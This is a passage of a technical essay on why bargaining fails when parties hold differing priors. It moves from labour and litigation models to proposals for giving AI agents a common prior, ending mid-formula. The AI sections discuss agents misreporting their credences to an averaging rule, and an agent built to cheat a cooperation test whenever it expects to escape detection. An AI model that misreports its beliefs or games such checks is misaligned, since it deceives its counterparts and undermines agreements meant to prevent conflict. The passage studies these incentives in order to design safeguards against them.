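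Suppose a union and a firm are dividing a dollar that will be worth 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Each day, a mediator picks one of them to make an offer. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer can take everything, because the other would get nothing by refusing. If each is sure of being picked tomorrow, each expects 70 cents from waiting. Satisfying both today would take $1.40, so they wait, and both know from the start that they will.

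They can settle today if they aren't too optimistic. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of being picked, each expects 49 cents from waiting, so a dollar is enough to satisfy both. At 75%, each expects 52.5 cents, and they would need $1.05 to settle. This condition is similar to the settlement condition for war, except that the shrinking of the dollar replaces the cost of fighting. Landes and Posner used a similar two-period model in the early 1970s to explain why some lawsuits go to trial.

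### Why lasting optimism can lead to immediate agreement

Now the union and the firm have four days. The dollar still loses 30% of its value each day, and each side is always sure that it will make all the remaining offers.

| Day | What each side expects from waiting, as a share of the money left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Whoever makes the offer takes everything |
| 3 | 0.70 | No agreement, since they would need 1.40 |
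| 2 | 0.49 | Agreement, and whoever makes the offer keeps 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.36 | Agreement, and whoever makes the offer keeps 0.64 |

On day 2, both know that they would fail to agree on day 3, so waiting means waiting until day 4, when only 49% of the money will be left. There is enough on day 2 to give each of them that much, so they agree. On day 1, each is certain that it will make the offer on day 2, but that offer would get it only 51% of what is left by then, which is worth 36 cents today. They therefore settle on day 1, although they disagree completely about who would make the later offers.

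The same reasoning works for longer negotiations. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of the money that survives each round, and let $S_{t+1}$ be the sum of the shares that the two sides expect at the start of the next round. They agree in round $t$ if $\delta S_{t+1}$ is at most 1, and the side making the offer gains the remaining $1 - \delta S_{t+1}$. Before they know who that will be, the shares they expect add up to

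$$S_t = 1 + y_t\,(1 - \delta S_{t+1}).$$

If the parties have high hopes for the next round, making the offer in this round gains little, so they have little to be optimistic about in this round. Suppose $S_{t+1}$ is at least 1 and low enough for agreement. Then $S_t$ is at most $2 - \delta$, or 1.3 in the example. One round earlier this is worth 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, which is less than 1, so they would agree then too. As long as $y_t$ is never negative, $S_t$ is also at least 1, and the same argument applies to every earlier round.

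Yildiz concluded that if both sides will stay optimistic for long enough, and both know it, they agree immediately. Each side expects less from waiting because it knows that a stubborn opponent will still be stubborn later. This result follows from ruling out, step by step, strategies that a rational bargainer would never use, so it does not depend on the assumption Dekel and colleagues criticized, that players with different priors know each other's strategies.

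A deadline can still cause delay if it is close. Suppose the money shrinks by 1% a round and each side is certain it will make the final offer. They will wait for a deadline up to 68 rounds away, because each expects to get more than half of today's money by waiting. Simsek and Yildiz describe last-minute agreement as one of the most robust findings about bargaining. They attribute it to optimism about a short period that will suddenly and strongly test beliefs about bargaining prospects. Deadlines can also cause trouble without optimism. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), an absentminded bargainer may turn down the last offer because he does not realize time is running out.

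### Exceptions to immediate agreement

Yildiz's theorem covers optimism about shares in a future agreement, but not optimism about what a side could get on its own. Suppose the union and the firm are each sure that tomorrow it could leave with 80% of the remaining money, while the other would get nothing by leaving. Leaving tomorrow is then worth 56 cents to each today, and no division of a dollar gives both that much. A longer negotiation does not help, because neither needs the other's consent to leave. If this optimism lasts, the talks can break down altogether.

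Optimism can also cause delay when it is hidden. Suppose the union is certain that it will make every offer, and the firm probably agrees, but there is a small chance that the firm privately expects to make the next offer. With 30% of the money lost each round, such a firm would want 21 cents today. If the union is more than 79% sure that the firm is not of this kind, it does better to offer nothing and risk a refusal. It would have offered the 21 cents if it had known that the firm expected to make the next offer. A Threatener takes the same kind of gamble when it makes a high demand without knowing whether the Target is prepared.

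Adding more parties can also cause delay. Ali (2006) studied bargaining among more than two sides, where even lasting optimism can prevent immediate agreement.

Optimists can also do well when others know how optimistic they are. If the other side's beliefs are firm, a bargainer gets the largest share when everyone knows it is certain that it will make all the remaining offers. Yildiz pointed out that if two bargainers could openly choose their beliefs beforehand, both choosing extreme optimism would be an equilibrium, and they would still agree at once. If their beliefs were private, each would have a reason to pretend to be optimistic, which would probably lead to delay.

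### Waiting for the other side to learn

In the cases so far, events have not changed what either side believes about future offers. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) lets both sides learn from who gets to make offers. Each side thinks its bargaining position is strong, so it expects events to prove it right. If it expects the other side to change its mind soon, it can be worth delaying agreement until then.

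Suppose the union starts as if it had made 8 of the last 10 offers, while the firm starts as if the union had made only 2 of them. Both update on every pick by Bayes' rule. After $t$ rounds, their optimism is $6/(10+t)$, whoever the mediator has picked. The dollar now shrinks by 1% a round.

In the first round, the amounts they expect from waiting add up to about $1.09, so they cannot settle. In Yildiz's model, they settle in the twelfth round, when the dollar has shrunk to about 90 cents. Both could have worked out this date at the start, because the mediator's picks affect only how they divide the money. Private information, by contrast, usually makes delay possible but not certain, and some bargainers settle immediately.

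The union and the firm still disagree when they settle. Their optimism has fallen from 0.6 to 0.29, and would take almost 600 rounds to fall so low that it could never cause delay. They settle because they are learning more slowly, so neither side expects to persuade the other fast enough to make up for the shrinking dollar. The first round reduces their optimism by about 0.05, but by the twelfth, another round would reduce it by only about 0.01.

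If the two sides started with firmer beliefs, as if one had seen 80 union offers out of 100 and the other had seen 20, their initial optimism would still be 0.6, but they would agree at once. In this model, people settle sooner when their beliefs are harder to change. Evidence narrows the disagreement, as it did for the countries that learned from battles, but the prospect of evidence also makes both sides wait.

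Letting the two sides bet on what they disagree about may help. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, Yildiz found that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the parties can arrange every efficient allocation, including ones that depend on future events. For example, a union and a firm that disagree about next year's profits could sign a contract now that ties wages to those profits. Such a bet requires an event that both sides can observe and a contract that somebody will enforce.

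### Fear of raising the other side's hopes

In *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, Friedenberg (2019) showed that agreement can be delayed even when both sides know the payoffs and the possible moves. Each side correctly predicts what the other will do and is unsure only about how the other would react to an unexpected move. A bargainer may hold back a good offer because it fears the offer would make the other side more optimistic about what it could get later. Friedenberg calls this second-order optimism.

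Suppose a dollar shrinks by 10% each round, and side A considers offering side B half of it. A fears that this offer would convince B that it can get 60% of the remaining 90 cents in the next round. Waiting would then be worth 54 cents to B, so B would refuse the 50 cents. A therefore keeps making poor offers, which B refuses as expected. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why negotiations fail* (2014), Friedenberg gives the example of territorial negotiations, where one side might be willing to give up more land but fears that a concession would encourage the other to keep its hard line.

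In the paper's supplement, Friedenberg calculates how much each side must get for such a delay to be rational. The side that makes the first offer can always secure a share of about $1 - \delta$ by offering the rest, because the other side could not get more than $\delta$ even by taking everything in the next round. The other side can refuse and then make the same kind of offer, which secures it about $\delta(1-\delta)$. A late agreement must be worth at least as much to each side as the share it could secure this way. If 10% is lost each round, the agreement can come as late as the sixteenth round, when only about a fifth of the money is left.

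Friedenberg's bargainer and Clifton's Threatener both act on a belief about the other side's beliefs. The Threatener overestimates how afraid the Target already is, and discovers the mistake when the Target refuses. The bargainer worries that its own offer would raise the other side's hopes, so it never makes the offer and never finds out whether the worry was justified. Both sides in Friedenberg's model also know all the payoffs, so there is no fact about which their priors could differ. The problem requires only that they be unsure what would follow a move that neither expects.

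Friedenberg argues that this explanation fits long relationships better than one based on private information. A firm that has negotiated with the same union for decades has already seen it make concessions and has probably learned what its members want. Doubts about whether the union can compromise would explain a new strike only if the union might have become less able to compromise. She suggests that a mediator could get each side to promise privately to accept any offer within a certain range. The two sides would then agree on a good offer within that range before it could raise anyone's hopes.

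### Incompatible commitments

Bargaining can also fail because both sides commit to demands that add up to more than there is to divide. According to Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Vincent Crawford was the first to formalize Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle to convince others that one is committed. In Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers simultaneously try to commit to demands. Each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down and decides whether to do so. If their demands are incompatible and neither backs down, they reach no agreement. Cramton and Tracy, in *Strikes and Holdouts*, list these "uncertain commitments" among the explanations for inefficient bargaining that do not rest on the usual kind of private information.

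Suppose two sides each consider locking in a demand for 60% of a sum. If only one succeeds, the other accepts the remaining 40%. If neither does, they split the sum equally, and if both do, they get nothing. Let $r$ be a side's credence that the other is locked in. Locking in brings $0.6(1-r)$ on average, and staying flexible brings $0.4r + 0.5(1-r)$. Locking in is better if $r$ is below 0.2, so if both sides' credences are that low, both will try to lock in and could end up with nothing.

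If an attempt to lock in works half the time and both sides have accurate beliefs about each other, at most 4% of negotiations fail. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each tries to lock in 40% of the time and succeeds 20% of the time, so both are locked in, and the negotiation fails, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. In the equilibria where only one side tries, no negotiation fails.

Differing priors remove this limit. Suppose both sides' methods work nine times in ten, but each side thinks the other's works only one time in ten. Each then thinks there is at most a 10% chance that the other will be locked in, so both try, and 81% of negotiations fail. Learning what the other side believes would stop Clifton's Threatener, but it would not stop these two, because each would learn that the other was going to try and still expect that attempt to fail.

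The demand for 60% is also probably too low. A side would do better if it could demand everything 60% of the time and stay flexible the rest of the time. Against a flexible opponent, it would get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average instead of 0.6. Against one that had locked in 60%, it would get 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 instead of nothing. Pei uses a similar argument, from earlier work by Ellingsen and Miettinen, to show that in a single negotiation nobody commits to less than the whole sum.

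In Pei's own model, bargainers have a reason to ask for less. They divide a new sum in every period, and each can pay a small cost to commit to a demand. If their demands are incompatible, they lose only that period's sum. If neither commits, they repeat the last successful division, so one concession can become a lasting precedent. Pei shows that when both sides are patient and commitment costs little, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period and only rarely demand everything.

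This is encouraging for long relationships, but the same game has much worse equilibria. In one example, once a side has obtained everything, both sides demand everything so often that they lose almost all the value of later periods. Pei's bargainers also know each other's payoffs and strategies, while agents with differing priors may not know them.

A cautious bargainer can commit itself without a precise guess about the other side's beliefs. *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (2012) calculates the largest share a bargainer can guarantee itself by taking a suitable position, if it knows little more than that the other side is rational and thinks the bargainer might be committed. The share is 30% if the probability of becoming committed is one in ten, and 13% if it is one in a thousand. To guarantee this share, the bargainer demands it plus compensation for any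 delay. It would need to know more about its opponent to guarantee a larger share, such as 60%.

### Experiments on pretrial bargaining

In the 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues tested whether people settle less often when both sides are optimistic. They gave pairs of participants the same file on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and delay cost both sides money. If they failed, the judge's award determined what the defendant had to pay.

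In a 1993 experiment, plaintiffs guessed that the judge would award about $14,500 more than defendants guessed, on average, and pairs whose guesses were further apart settled less often. But the gaps may not have caused the failures to settle, because combative people might guess in their own favour and also refuse to compromise.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) describes a better test, in which Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer told some pairs their roles before they read the file and other pairs only afterwards.

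| | Learned roles before reading | Learned roles after reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Average gap between the two sides' guesses** | About $18,600 | About $6,900 |
| **Pairs that settled** | 72% | 94% |

Both groups read the same file and played for the same stakes, so the difference in settlement rates must come from when they learned their roles. The most natural explanation is that people who already knew their roles read the file in their own favour. Knowing their roles could also affect bargaining in other ways, for example by making each side more attached to its own idea of a fair settlement, which the experimenters also found to be biased.

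These results are consistent with Yildiz's theorem. The participants had little time and faced a single ruling if they failed to agree, so their situation was close to the two-day example. Yildiz notes that researchers who blame optimism for delay also report that people recognize other people's biases but not their own. In a long negotiation, both sides would then expect the disagreement to last, and his model predicts that they would settle immediately.

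### Is a self-serving bias a difference in priors?

Yildiz counts self-serving bias as a form of optimism without a common prior. The experiments partly fit this description, because both sides had the same file and still expected different awards. But the difference seems to have arisen mostly while they were reading, since participants who read the file before learning their roles expected much more similar awards. Those who knew their roles are better described as misreading the evidence than as starting from different priors.

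Fey and Ramsay's equivalence result suggests that this distinction may not matter for predicting whether a pair will settle, but it is more useful for deciding what to do about the disagreement. In a 1997 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. People who had just started with different priors would have less reason to converge after such an exercise.

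The participants would also find it hard to defend their beliefs under Hanson's condition. They knew that the experimenters had assigned the roles and that the assignment had no effect on the judge. A plaintiff who would have guessed a lower award as a defendant has good reason to distrust the higher guess. Real litigants can't dismiss their confidence so easily, since they may know things about their case that the other side doesn't.

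### When disagreement leads to agreement, delay or breakdown

The models predict different results depending on what the two sides disagree about and whether they expect the disagreement to last.

| Condition | Result | Does the model use differing priors? |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides know that both will stay optimistic about making offers for a long time | Immediate agreement | Yes |
| Both are very optimistic about one event in the near future, such as a ruling or a final offer | Delay until the event | Yes |
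| Each expects events to change the other's mind soon | Delay until learning slows down | Yes |
| Each is confident of doing well without the other's consent | Possible breakdown | Yes |
| One side does not know how optimistic the other is | Possible delay | Yes |
| Each fears that a good offer would raise the other's hopes | Possible delay | No |
| Both may lock in incompatible demands | Possible breakdown | No, but differing priors can make breakdown much more common |

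Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell which of these conditions caused a dispute. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out that an optimist and a risk-taker may hold out for the same settlement. A plaintiff who refuses $50,000 may expect to win more in court, or may expect less and enjoy the gamble. Dickinson therefore measured beliefs and risk attitudes separately in an experiment, which researchers can seldom do with real lawsuits or strikes.

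Evidence from labour disputes does not clearly favour optimism as the explanation for failed bargaining. Yildiz (2010) notes that negotiators settle more often under final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer, than when the arbitrator can impose any terms. Farber and Bazerman concluded in 1989 that optimism could not explain this difference. Strikes also seem to be more frequent and last longer when there is more uncertainty about private information, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. That supports the rival explanation based on private information, which does not need differing priors.

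## Could agents be given a common prior by agreement?

Two developers can agree, before they release their agents, on how those agents will form beliefs, whereas two people cannot easily decide to believe the same thing. Clifton listed three ways to do this. The developers could build one agent together, coordinate the whole design of two agents, or agree only on how their agents will set a common prior in encounters that might lead to a destructive conflict. Each option requires less cooperation than the one before.

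### The learning game

*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) defines a learning algorithm as a rule that takes everything an agent has observed so far and returns the policy it will follow next. In a learning game, two principals each choose an algorithm at the same time, and their agents then act for them. Each principal's payoff is the average reward its agent earns in the long run.

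Let $V_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ be principal 1's payoff when the principals choose the algorithms $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The pair is a learning equilibrium if, for every alternative $\sigma_1'$ and $\sigma_2'$,

$$V_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) \le V_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \quad \text{and} \quad V_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2') \le V_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

The principals' choice of agents is a Nash equilibrium, since neither could gain by deploying a different agent. Choosing an algorithm includes choosing a prior.

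A learning game usually has many equilibria, so Clifton and Riché want the principals to agree on a welfare function and choose an equilibrium that maximizes it. A welfare function measures how good a pair of payoffs is overall, for example by adding them.

### One agent for both developers

If the developers build a single agent, it has no second agent to threaten, and neither developer has to check that the other's agent keeps to the agreement. Clifton thought it unclear how likely developers were to do this. A commenter on his post added that there are good reasons to want many agents, since a single one would concentrate power and leave no backup if it failed.

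Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that developers who still disagree about the world do not need a common prior to instruct a joint agent. The result concerns Pareto optimal policies, which cannot be changed to benefit one principal without making another worse off. If the principals have the same beliefs, a theorem of Harsanyi's implies that such a policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights, but if their beliefs differ, the weights have to change over time.

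*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights would leave at least one of them expecting less than 27.

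The better policy multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot has seen. After an observation $o$, the robot chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$w_A P_A(o)\, E_A[U_A \mid o, a] + w_B P_B(o)\, E_B[U_B \mid o, a],$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the starting weights, and the robot uses each owner's own beliefs to estimate that owner's utility. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. She now has 90% of the total, so giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

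Alice needs more than two thirds of the weight to get everything. If she had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the robot would split the cake whatever its colour. But after two separate observations that each favoured her by 60 to 40, her weight would be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, which is enough.

The policy settles a bet between the owners that each expects to win. They still have to bargain over the starting weights, but not over whose prior is right.

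Critch and Russell assume that the owners have common knowledge of each other's priors, which they call a critical assumption. Without it, an owner could gain by lying about their prior. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake is red but claims to be only 50% sure. If the cake is red, she has 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83% of the weight and still gets all of it. If it is green, she has 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 36%, which is just enough for the robot to split it. By her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob, by his, expects only 18.

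The arrangement also has to hold after someone loses the bet. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a simple version on a simulated frozen lake. Each principal wanted the agent to reach a different square. Principal 1 believed that the agent's moves always worked, and principal 2 believed that each move had a 0.8 probability of working. When every move worked, the agent first headed for principal 2's square, then turned towards principal 1's after eight successes in a row. By then, principal 2's weight relative to principal 1's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, because principal 2 had given those successes a lower probability.

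Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each step, to see when it might be tempted to stop cooperating. Principal 2 expected a good reward until the agent turned, and then its expectations dropped sharply. In a second world, where moves could fail, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so it lost all its weight at once. A developer in that position gains nothing more from the joint agent and may prefer to build its own, which would mean two agents again.

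### Two agents that form the same credence

In Clifton's second option, the developers keep two agents but coordinate their algorithms. Let $H$ be the data both agents have observed. The developers choose a function $p(H)$ that turns these data into a credence that the Threatener is a Commitment type, and build both agents to use it. Both agents then compare the same number with the critical risk, so in Clifton's model no threat is carried out.

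However, unless the agreement is also a learning equilibrium, one of the developers has a reason to break it. Suppose the agreed function gives 0.3, but the Target's developer privately thinks the right figure is 0.05. A Target that follows the agreement gives in and loses 1. By its developer's own estimate, a Target that refuses loses only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the developer would rather deploy that one. If the developer does so secretly, the Threatener commits believing that the agreement holds, and a real threat is carried out.

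Clifton and Riché propose to discourage such cheating with an algorithm called learning tit-for-tat, which cooperates while the other agent seems to be learning the cooperative policy and punishes it otherwise. The algorithm can observe the other agent's actions but not its policy, so it has to infer cheating statistically, by comparing how well two models fit those actions. One is a model of an agent that is learning to cooperate, and the other is a model of an agent that could be doing anything.

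Clifton and Riché tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game in which two players collect coins. Copies of the algorithm learned to cooperate with each other. They also did well against an agent built to simulate the test and cheat whenever it expected to get away with it. That agent ended up cooperating too, apparently because it foresaw the punishment.

The experiments ran over thousands of short episodes, so there was plenty of time to detect and punish cheating. But a Target that will face one catastrophic threat may never reveal beforehand which credence it uses, so the developers would probably have to inspect each other's agents, and a credence may be hard to find inside a neural network.

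### A rule for the most dangerous encounters

Clifton's third option lets developers design their agents as they like, provided the agents switch to an agreed method of setting a common prior when the stakes are high. An obvious method is to have both agents report their credences and use the average. Clifton pointed out that the Target would want to understate its credence.

Suppose the Target thinks that 12% of agents like the Threatener are Commitment types, and the Threatener thinks 16% are. If both report honestly, the average is 14% and the Target has to pay 1. If the Target reports 2% instead, the average falls to 9%, the Threatener makes no threat, and the Target keeps its money.

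The Threatener has the opposite incentive. If it reports 1, the average is at least 0.5 whatever the Target reports. If the Threatener can choose how much to demand, the Target's best reply is still to report 0, because a lower average means a smaller demand. The average is therefore 0.5 whatever the two agents believe. The Threatener could then demand almost 5 from a Target that, by its own credence, should pay no more than 1.2.

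Clifton suggests a method that does not ask the agents what they believe. The developers agree on a loss function $L$, which measures how badly a credence fits the data that both agents have observed, and the agents adopt the credence with the smallest loss:

$$p(H) = \arg\min_p L(p, H).$$

Suppose the shared record contains five refused threats, one carried out (recorded as 1) and four not (recorded as 0). A common choice is to add up the squared differences between $p$ and these five numbers, a sum that is smallest when $p$ is their average, 0.2. If the developers add up the absolute differences instead, the total is $(1 - p) + 4p = 1 + 3p$, which is smallest when $p$ is 0.

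The Target's developer would like the second measure, but the other developer could fairly object that it treats something that has just happened as impossible. Rejecting that measure would not end the argument, because five cases are very few and both developers may want to combine them with what they already knew. One might propose starting as if three of ten earlier threats had been carried out, and the other as if one of twenty had.

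| Agreed rule | Common credence | Result if the Threatener is a Commitment type and demands 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain differences** | 0 | No threat |
| **Squared differences** | 0.20 | The Target pays |
| **Squared differences, starting from 3 in 10** | 0.27 | The Target pays |
| **Squared differences, starting from 1 in 20** | 0.08 | No threat |

Any of these rules prevents the threat from being carried out if both agents use it. But the developers may repeat their original conflict as a disagreement over which rule to use, because the Threatener's developer gains 1 under the second and third rules, at the Target's expense, and nothing under the others. If each developer insists on its own starting point, the Threatener uses 0.27 and commits, the Target uses 0.08 and refuses, and the threat is carried out.

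Agents often have several ways to cooperate and prefer different ones. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how this causes trouble for independently trained agents.

The data may also fit more than one explanation equally well. In the example of the Responder that turns down unfair offers, a dislike of unfairness and a concern for reputation predict the same refusals, as Clifton explained. Both explanations therefore have the same loss, so the developers would have to agree on how to break the tie.

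Still, the developers are in a better position to settle this than their agents will be. If neither developer knows which agent will make the threats, and each role is equally likely, each can expect to gain as the Threatener what it loses under a rule as the Target. Almost any common rule is then better for both than none. The argument is weaker for a developer that expects its agent to be the Target most of the time, perhaps because it has more to lose or has promised never to make threats. Such a developer will hold out for a rule that produces low credences.

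### When would an agent accept the procedure?

If the developers have not bound their agents to the procedure, each agent has to decide in a particular encounter whether to use it. Clifton left this question open, but speculated that a Threatener might accept if it thought its threat was likely enough to fail otherwise.

Suppose the Threatener can bind itself and thinks there is an 80% chance that the Target would give in if they didn't use the procedure. Committing is then worth 0.4, as before. With the procedure, the Threatener gets 1 if the common credence is above 0.1, and otherwise it makes no threat and gets 0. It should therefore accept the procedure if it thinks the chance of a common credence above 0.1 is more than 40%.

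Without the procedure, the Target, whose credence is 0.05, would refuse any threat and expects to lose 0.5. With the procedure, it loses 1 after a high result and nothing after a low one, so it should accept the procedure if it thinks the chance of a high result is less than 50%. If both agents put that chance at 45%, they both accept.

This works only while the result is uncertain. The agents have the same data and know the rule, so they can usually calculate the result before they agree to be bound by it. The Target will prefer no agreement if the result is high, and the Threatener will prefer none if it is low. Either way, one of them refuses, and the threat might again be carried out.

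The Threatener also could not safely infer from a refusal to take part that the Target has a low credence, because a Target with a high credence would then refuse too, to give the same impression.

Agents, or developers acting for them, could avoid this problem by accepting the procedure before the relevant data come in. A procedure that never left either side worse off would also avoid it, which is the aim of safe Pareto improvements. But developers cannot foresee every encounter. The commenter who defended having many agents thought developers might be able to coordinate on far fewer cases than their agents would eventually meet.

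### Reaching agreement by exchanging messages

Aumann's theorem implies that agents with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree, but it puts no limit on how long they must talk before their credences match. Scott Aaronson's *The complexity of agreement* (2005) gives a limit for agents that want their estimates to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. If they have a common prior, the number of messages they need depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of agents, but not on the number of possible states of the world.

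*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), which is mainly about how humans and AI systems could agree on what the systems should value, drops the assumption of a common prior. Each of $N$ agents starts with its own prior over $D$ possible states for each of $M$ questions. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates. When an announcement surprises a listener, the listener can rule out some states, as Bob ruled out the number 3 when Ann repeated her credence. After enough announcements, a single prior could have produced all the agents' current beliefs. The agents adopt such a prior and follow Aaronson's method from there.

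Nayebi proved that the number of messages required grows no faster than

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}.$$

The first term covers the search for a common prior, and the second covers the agreement that follows. The search takes longer when there are more states, because the agents may have to eliminate them a few at a time. If they kept eliminating states until everyone knew the true one, their priors would no longer matter. Halving the permitted gap $\varepsilon$ quadruples the second term.

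Nayebi also proved that no method can always succeed with fewer than about $M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. This is a serious obstacle if thousands of agents have to agree about thousands of values, but the minimum is only a few bits if a Threatener and a Target have to agree about one question.

Real agents cannot calculate exact probabilities and have to estimate them from samples, which can take far more computation. Nayebi gives the example of two agents that already share a prior, want only very rough agreement on one question, and need their messages to resemble those of ideal Bayesians only loosely. Guaranteeing this still takes around $10^{10^{13}}$ steps, vastly more than the number of atoms in the universe, though a better method might need far fewer. Another result is more relevant to rare disasters. If two priors differ only slightly, agents that use this kind of sampling may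 need a number of samples inversely proportional to the difference. Priors that differ by one part in a million could require about a million samples.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that even fully cooperative agents may need arbitrarily many bits to reach agreement by exchanging beliefs about the best action. This can happen even in games where a short conversation of another kind would be enough.

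None of these guarantees covers agents with opposed interests. Nayebi's agents report their estimates honestly, and each knows what the others could have learned. Nayebi describes this as a best case and expects that strategic misreporting would only make agreement harder. A Threatener and a Target would have a strong incentive to misreport, just as they would if they were averaging their credences.

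Honest agents, however, would hardly need the protocol. The Target's first truthful message would reveal its credence, and Clifton's Threatener needs to know only that to avoid making a threat that would fail, even if the two never shared a prior.

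## Can the harm be limited without a common prior?

If the Target could check whether the Threatener had bound itself, it would not need a prior about Commitment types, and the Threatener would not have to guess the Target's credence. Alternatively, the agents could keep their different beliefs and arrange for a failed threat to do less damage.

### Proving what is private

Once agents can prove what they have, withholding proof suggests that they don't have it. A Threatener that claims to be bound but shows no commitment device is probably bluffing. Targets with the best defences will show them to be left alone. Those with slightly weaker defences would then look undefended if they stayed silent, so they show theirs too, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker group in turn. Economists call this unraveling, and Clifton notes that it can sometimes lead agents to disclose everything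 without any agreement.

Unraveling can stop if the proof would also reveal something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts Slantchev and Tarar's example of a country that does not know whether its rival is strong. As before, a strong rival wants at least 0.6 of the territory. Suppose it could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of its two bases is undefended. The other country would gain 0.1 by raiding the undefended base and lose 0.2 by raiding the wrong one, so it would raid after an inspection but not if it had to guess. If the rival would lose 0.3 from the raid, it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

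Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that can inspect the other's device before revealing anything. The rival's device reveals the rival's strength and weak point only if the other device is bound to offer an acceptable settlement and not to raid. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side.

Two such programs could wait for each other forever. Di Giovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program simulate the other, with a small chance at each step that it cooperates without checking further. A shared random signal makes both programs do this at the same time, so the chain of simulations ends.

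They proved that these devices can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each type at least what it could expect if the others punished it. So there is always an efficient equilibrium, in which no agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Agreements ordinarily also have to remove every incentive to lie about one's type, but these don't, because the devices can disclose only the truth.

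The model assumes a common prior from which the agents' types are drawn. If the agents had different priors, each would have to find the arrangement worthwhile by its own beliefs, and the theorem does not show that they would. After disclosure, neither agent needs a prior about the other's type. But two countries that put their own chances of winning at 0.7 and 0.6 could inspect each other's armies thoroughly and still disagree about who would win.

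An efficient outcome can also be bad for the Target. When the Target gives in, it loses 1 and the Threatener gains 1, so this outcome is as efficient as one with no threat.

Di Giovanni and Clifton say that no existing institution or AI system is transparent enough for their scheme. Revealing a program may also reveal secrets stored in it. They suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices agree to disclose. Agents from different developers might still be unable to read each other's commitments. Clifton adds that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other well enough for the scheme, and that an agent in a hurry may not build a more transparent successor first.

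### More proof can mean more threats

Suppose 5% of Threateners can bind themselves, and everyone knows that Targets have a credence of 0.05 that a given Threatener can do so. If nobody can prove a commitment, Targets refuse and Commitment types make no threats. If Commitment types can prove their commitments, they all make threats, and almost every Target pays.

Some Targets may refuse even a proven threat. Suppose one in ten has secretly bound itself never to pay. A Commitment type that can prove its commitment then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from a threat. Other Threateners had no use for a commitment device that nobody could verify, but they will now buy a verifiable one if it costs less than 0.7.

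| | Encounters in which a threat is carried out | Average loss to the Target |
|---|---|---|
| **No proof, and the Threatener knows the Target's credence is 0.05** | None | 0 |
| **No proof, and the Threatener thinks the Target's credence is 0.3** | 5% | 0.5 |
| **Proof, and 5% of Threateners have a device** | 0.5% | 0.095 |
| **Proof, and every Threatener has a device** | 10% | 1.9 |

Proof helps if Threateners would otherwise have misjudged their Targets and it does not attract many new Threateners. Otherwise it can leave Targets worse off than if nobody could prove anything. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could embolden agents to commit to threats more often and so increase total losses from conflict. He reports that some of his group's unpublished modelling supports this.

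Targets that never pay could protect themselves by proving that they are committed to refusing. Others would then want to commit too, and each side would have a reason to do so before the other. Even with proof available, the two sides can make incompatible commitments if both commit before either can check what the other has done.

### Surrogate goals

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. If $p$ stands for the strategies of all the agents and $f$ for the change, then for every agent $i$ and every $p$ under consideration,

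$$U_i(f(p)) \ge U_i(p),$$

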